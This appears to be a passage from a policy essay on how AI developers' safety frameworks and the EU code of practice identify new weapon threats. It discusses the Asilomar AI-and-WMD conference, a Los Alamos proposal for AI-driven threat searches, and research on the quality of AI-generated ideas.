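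The 2025 version also removed an early warning. In 2023, a model counted as "high" risk if it helped an expert develop any new chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat, even a weak one. OpenAI explained that weak new threats are a leading indicator of catastrophic ones. In the 2025 version, a model counts as "high" risk if it helps novices make known chemical or biological threats, and new threats count only if they are highly dangerous.

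### What other developers and the EU require

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a separate threshold for new chemical and biological weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. It also has a threshold for AI that could automate or dramatically speed up research in fields where rapid progress could upset the balance of power, with "weapons development" as one example.

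This is the closest any of these policies comes to covering a weapon that nobody has described, because an evaluator could measure general research ability without knowing what the research would produce. But Anthropic adds that "for now, our evaluations will focus specifically on AI R&D", reasoning that this field is easier to assess and that faster AI research could soon speed up research in all other fields. That is a good argument for testing AI research first, but it would fail if a model became very good at weapons engineering before it could automate AI research.

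The nonprofit evaluator METR examined the claim in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that the company's models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automated research in any field. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR was criticizing the evidence, and the risk may still have been low.

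Anthropic must publish such a risk report every three to six months and state its "criteria for determining which catastrophic risks" it assesses, so readers can challenge omissions. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi objected that the August 2026 edition left cyberattacks out of its main threat models.

Developers can also learn of new threats from what their users try to do. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and conventional weapons development is one of its seven areas of harm. Such monitoring doesn't require anyone to imagine a threat in advance, but it finds the threat only after someone has started work on it, and only if they use a model that the company can monitor.

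Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets capability levels at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) states that its assessments include "systematic risk identification", and in April 2026 it added another set of levels for some areas. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the update an improvement but criticises the company for still relying on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

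The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains the clearest duty to look beyond a fixed list of threats. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must always assess four "systemic" risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also list other risks that their model could pose and examine each one to decide whether it is systemic. The code suggests expert panels as one source of information, along with literature reviews, incident records and forecasts, but it doesn't require a panel.

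OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company meets the code and a similar Californian law. OpenAI writes that its process draws on "our own internal research and signals" and, where appropriate, on outside experts and governments. The process led to the same four categories that the code makes compulsory. The unpublished documents may discuss others, but on the public evidence, the duty to search has not yet added a new kind of threat to OpenAI's list.

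The code has, however, affected how OpenAI treats a known threat. In April 2025 the company dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks because it did not fit the new criteria. Five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. The EU had meanwhile made the subject compulsory, so it is now back in OpenAI's governance framework, where the company calls its approach "exploratory". Three organisations made different decisions about much the same risk within half a year, which suggests that the choice of categories depends heavily on who makes it.

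| Text | Main areas | How a new area can enter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | A team looks for unknown risks and argues for adding them |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Biology and chemistry; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | It meets five criteria, or becomes a research category first |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | The company applies its own published criteria |
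| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation; AI research and misaligned AI | The company identifies it during risk assessment |
| EU code, 2025 | Four compulsory risks | Signatories must look for others and assess them |

All these texts allow for new threats, but none requires regular meetings with outsiders to look for them. Stelling and colleagues likewise gave companies low scores on their commitments to identify new kinds of risk.

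### The Asilomar meeting

A group of arms-control specialists wants to set up such meetings. On 8 and 9 April 2026, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought together more than 100 people to discuss how AI might affect nuclear and biological weapons. According to its announcement, *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026), they included staff from AI companies, US national laboratories, foreign ministries and universities. They met at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had agreed on precautions for genetic engineering in 1975.

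The organisers then issued seven principles in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026). Under the fourth, developers should "assess emerging capabilities before their release" and consider how these might lower practical barriers to weapons or change the incentives to use them. The conference's secretariat adopted the principles after the discussions, so some attendees may not agree with them.

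The organisers' most practical proposal is a standing forum where AI companies and weapons specialists would "jointly determine which emerging capabilities warrant closer scrutiny or limits" (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*). The companies may be the first to notice a new capability, but they need the specialists to judge whether it creates a real danger. The forum would help most with the first two steps from idea to test, where each side has only part of the knowledge.

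Shaw and colleagues report that several leading AI companies and several states have endorsed a continuing process. They plan a second conference for April 2027, with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. A yearly conference would be too slow for companies that release new models every few months, so the forum would need permanent staff or frequent smaller meetings. Its members would also need to agree on confidentiality and have a way to pass a threat to evaluators. Since the process covers only nuclear and biological dangers, there could still be no one responsible for other kinds of threats.

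### A lone attacker with a virus

The organisers also think people who study misuse concentrate too much on weak attackers. Shaw and colleagues use the phrase "bomb in a cave" for the fear that AI will let a terrorist group or a technically weak state overcome the obstacles to getting a weapon. They consider this fear legitimate, especially in biology, but think more of the danger may lie elsewhere. For example, AI could help a technically advanced country overcome the last obstacles to a nuclear weapon, or help a nuclear power design better warheads.

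Hersman, who used to direct the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Nelson make a similar complaint about tests, writing that the field is "overly focused on a single 'lone wolf virus terrorist' model" and pays too little attention to states and organised groups. They add that a test about viruses can't substitute for one about chemical weapons or explosives, because the technical steps differ.

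OpenAI's text supports part of this criticism. The company gives priority to biological tests and also uses them as indicators for chemical weapons, since biological threats could be more severe. The usual focus on biological weapons and beginners has some justification, because a pandemic could kill far more people than a chemical attack, and a beginner may gain more from a chatbot than a state with its own weapons scientists. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons also answers part of the criticism, because it concerns a team that has millions of dollars and includes recent graduates of leading doctoral programmes.

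States, chemical weapons and explosives are known threats. Covering them better could prevent more deaths than searching for new threats, but it would not reveal a weapon that is missing from every list.

### The Los Alamos proposal

Three researchers associated with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, want to give that search to machines. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) starts with how governments used to judge what their rivals might discover. All countries worked from the same science, with limited numbers of talented people and similar timescales, so if American scientists had tried hard to find a way to defeat submarines and failed, others had probably failed too.

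They argue that AI breaks this connection. AI systems can explore routes that people haven't considered and combine ideas from distant fields, so the failure of human scientists no longer shows that a discovery is out of reach. No theory can predict what 100,000 AI agents might discover on a supercomputer, and a government can find out only by running such a search itself.

The argument also depends on cost. Generous and colleagues imagine six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, who together produce one promising idea for breaking codes each year, at a cost of about $1.44 million. They also estimate that AI could generate and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, an AI idea would cost 30 cents, so it would be equally good value even if its chance of success were about one five-millionth of the human idea's.

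One proposal is for an "AI Factory for Defense Science" at the national laboratories. It would search for threats on a large scale, in the hope of warning decision-makers after a powerful AI system is created but before it spreads to others.

Generous and colleagues are right on their central point, that human failure is weaker evidence of impossibility than it used to be. AI's recent successes in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof, weaken it further. They also guess that rivals are already evaluating tens of thousands of possible military breakthroughs a week, or soon will be, but they give no evidence. They acknowledge that, as far as they knew, AI had not yet produced a breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. Their laboratory would also benefit from the investment.

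The proposal also works best when someone has already defined the problem. Its economic case applies to a "well-defined technical challenge" whose answer is easy to check, such as a faster method for breaking codes. Such a search could discover a new way to do something that planners already fear. To find an unlisted weapon, the agents would also have to think of the goal, and there would be no simple way to check whether it was worth pursuing.

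### How good are the ideas?

Nobody has published a comparison of how well AI models and expert panels identify new weapon threats. Researchers have tested AI-generated ideas in safer fields, with mixed results.

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 specialists in language technology. Some wrote research ideas, and others judged these alongside an AI model's ideas without knowing which were which. The judges rated the AI's ideas higher for novelty, with an average of 5.64 out of 10 compared with 4.84 for the specialists' ideas, but slightly lower for feasibility.

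The same team then tested whether the ideas worked. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. When reviewers judged the finished projects, scores for the AI's ideas fell much more than scores for the human ideas, enough to remove the AI's lead. Ideas that look original on paper may be ones that specialists have avoided for practical reasons. A threat panel that scored AI suggestions from short descriptions could overrate them in the same way.

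Models' ideas also lack variety. When Si and colleagues had the model produce 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were not duplicates. *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) found a similar lack of variety when people used the chatbot for help. In a task to invent a toy from a brick and a fan, only 6% of the ideas developed with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% in the comparison group. Different models also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, and most of the answers compared it to a river or a weaver.

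100,000 agents may therefore explore far fewer ideas than their number suggests. Organisers can increase the variety by giving agents different roles, facts or starting points, and newer models may repeat themselves less. But the similarity between models also helps defenders, because a government that runs its own search will find many of the same ideas as a rival using a similar model. The search would be a better guide to what the rival might discover than to everything that is possible.

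Feasibility is hard to judge from the number of AI discoveries alone. Generous and colleagues cite an AI system that identified nearly 400,000 new stable materials, work that would have taken more than a century at the earlier rate. The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the results in 2024 and found little evidence that any compound was novel, credible and useful.

Some ideas proposed by AI have held up well. In 2025, Google's "AI co-scientist" took two days to propose an explanation for a puzzle in microbiology. A team at Imperial College London had spent years working out the same explanation and had not yet published it. But the scientists had given the system the question, and one of their earlier papers contained part of the answer.

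Forecasting is a different task from identifying threats, and AI systems are now very good at it. The forecasting platform Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. But people had already written those questions, with clear rules for deciding the answers. The result is therefore a good reason to let AI estimate when a listed threat might appear, but it is little evidence of whether AI would have put the threat on the list.

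Researchers could test that more directly in a field where a leaked list would do little harm. The conservation panel that chooses 15 issues each year could give the same brief to several AI models. Judges could then rate the panel's and the models' suggestions without knowing the source of each, and check ten years later which ones had mattered.

### Objections to a search by machine

A successful search for new threats would itself be hazardous, because its results could help an attacker. An expert panel might produce a few dozen dangerous ideas, while an AI system could produce thousands, some with working details, on computers that a spy or a careless employee might reach. Generous and colleagues expect nearly every part of the laboratories to use the new facility, which would make it harder to limit who sees what. The operators could reduce the danger by running threat searches on a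 separate, disconnected system and having the agents stop at a general description, although a general description is harder to check.

The cost advantage mostly disappears when checking requires physical work. The table uses the same invented team and adds the cost of testing each idea, whether from people or AI.

| Cost of checking one idea | Chance of success an AI idea needs, compared with a human idea |
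|---|---|
| Almost nothing | About 1 in 5 million |
| $10,000 | About 1 in 145 |
| $1 million | About 2 in 5 |

A computer can test a code-breaking method in seconds, but testing a new material or vehicle takes a workshop and months of trials. Fully testing a biological weapon could mean making it, which the Biological Weapons Convention forbids. Simulation can replace some physical testing, but it is least reliable for things that nobody has built.

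People would also have to review the output. If a search produced 1,000 ideas a week and each took an expert ten hours to review, the laboratory would need 250 full-time reviewers. AI could do the first sorting, but a model that failed to propose a certain kind of threat might also fail to recognise it.

A rival may see any search for new threats as a weapons programme, and this facility's stated purpose is "both to examine threats at scale and to develop capabilities". Generous and colleagues also suggest preparing many different means of attack, so that no single discovery could disarm the United States, and admit that this could "invite a destabilizing arms race". If American planners assume without evidence that rivals already run such searches, rivals can assume the same about the United States.

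These objections are weakest for software flaws. A computer can check these with little effort, defenders can often repair them, and a government that searches its own systems threatens nobody. The objections are strongest for biological weapons, where checks are slow and may be illegal, a leak could be disastrous, and other countries can't easily tell defence from attack. A government could start with its own software. Before deciding whether to extend the search to anything physical, it could have outside reviewers compare the agents' findings with what its human experts had already listed.
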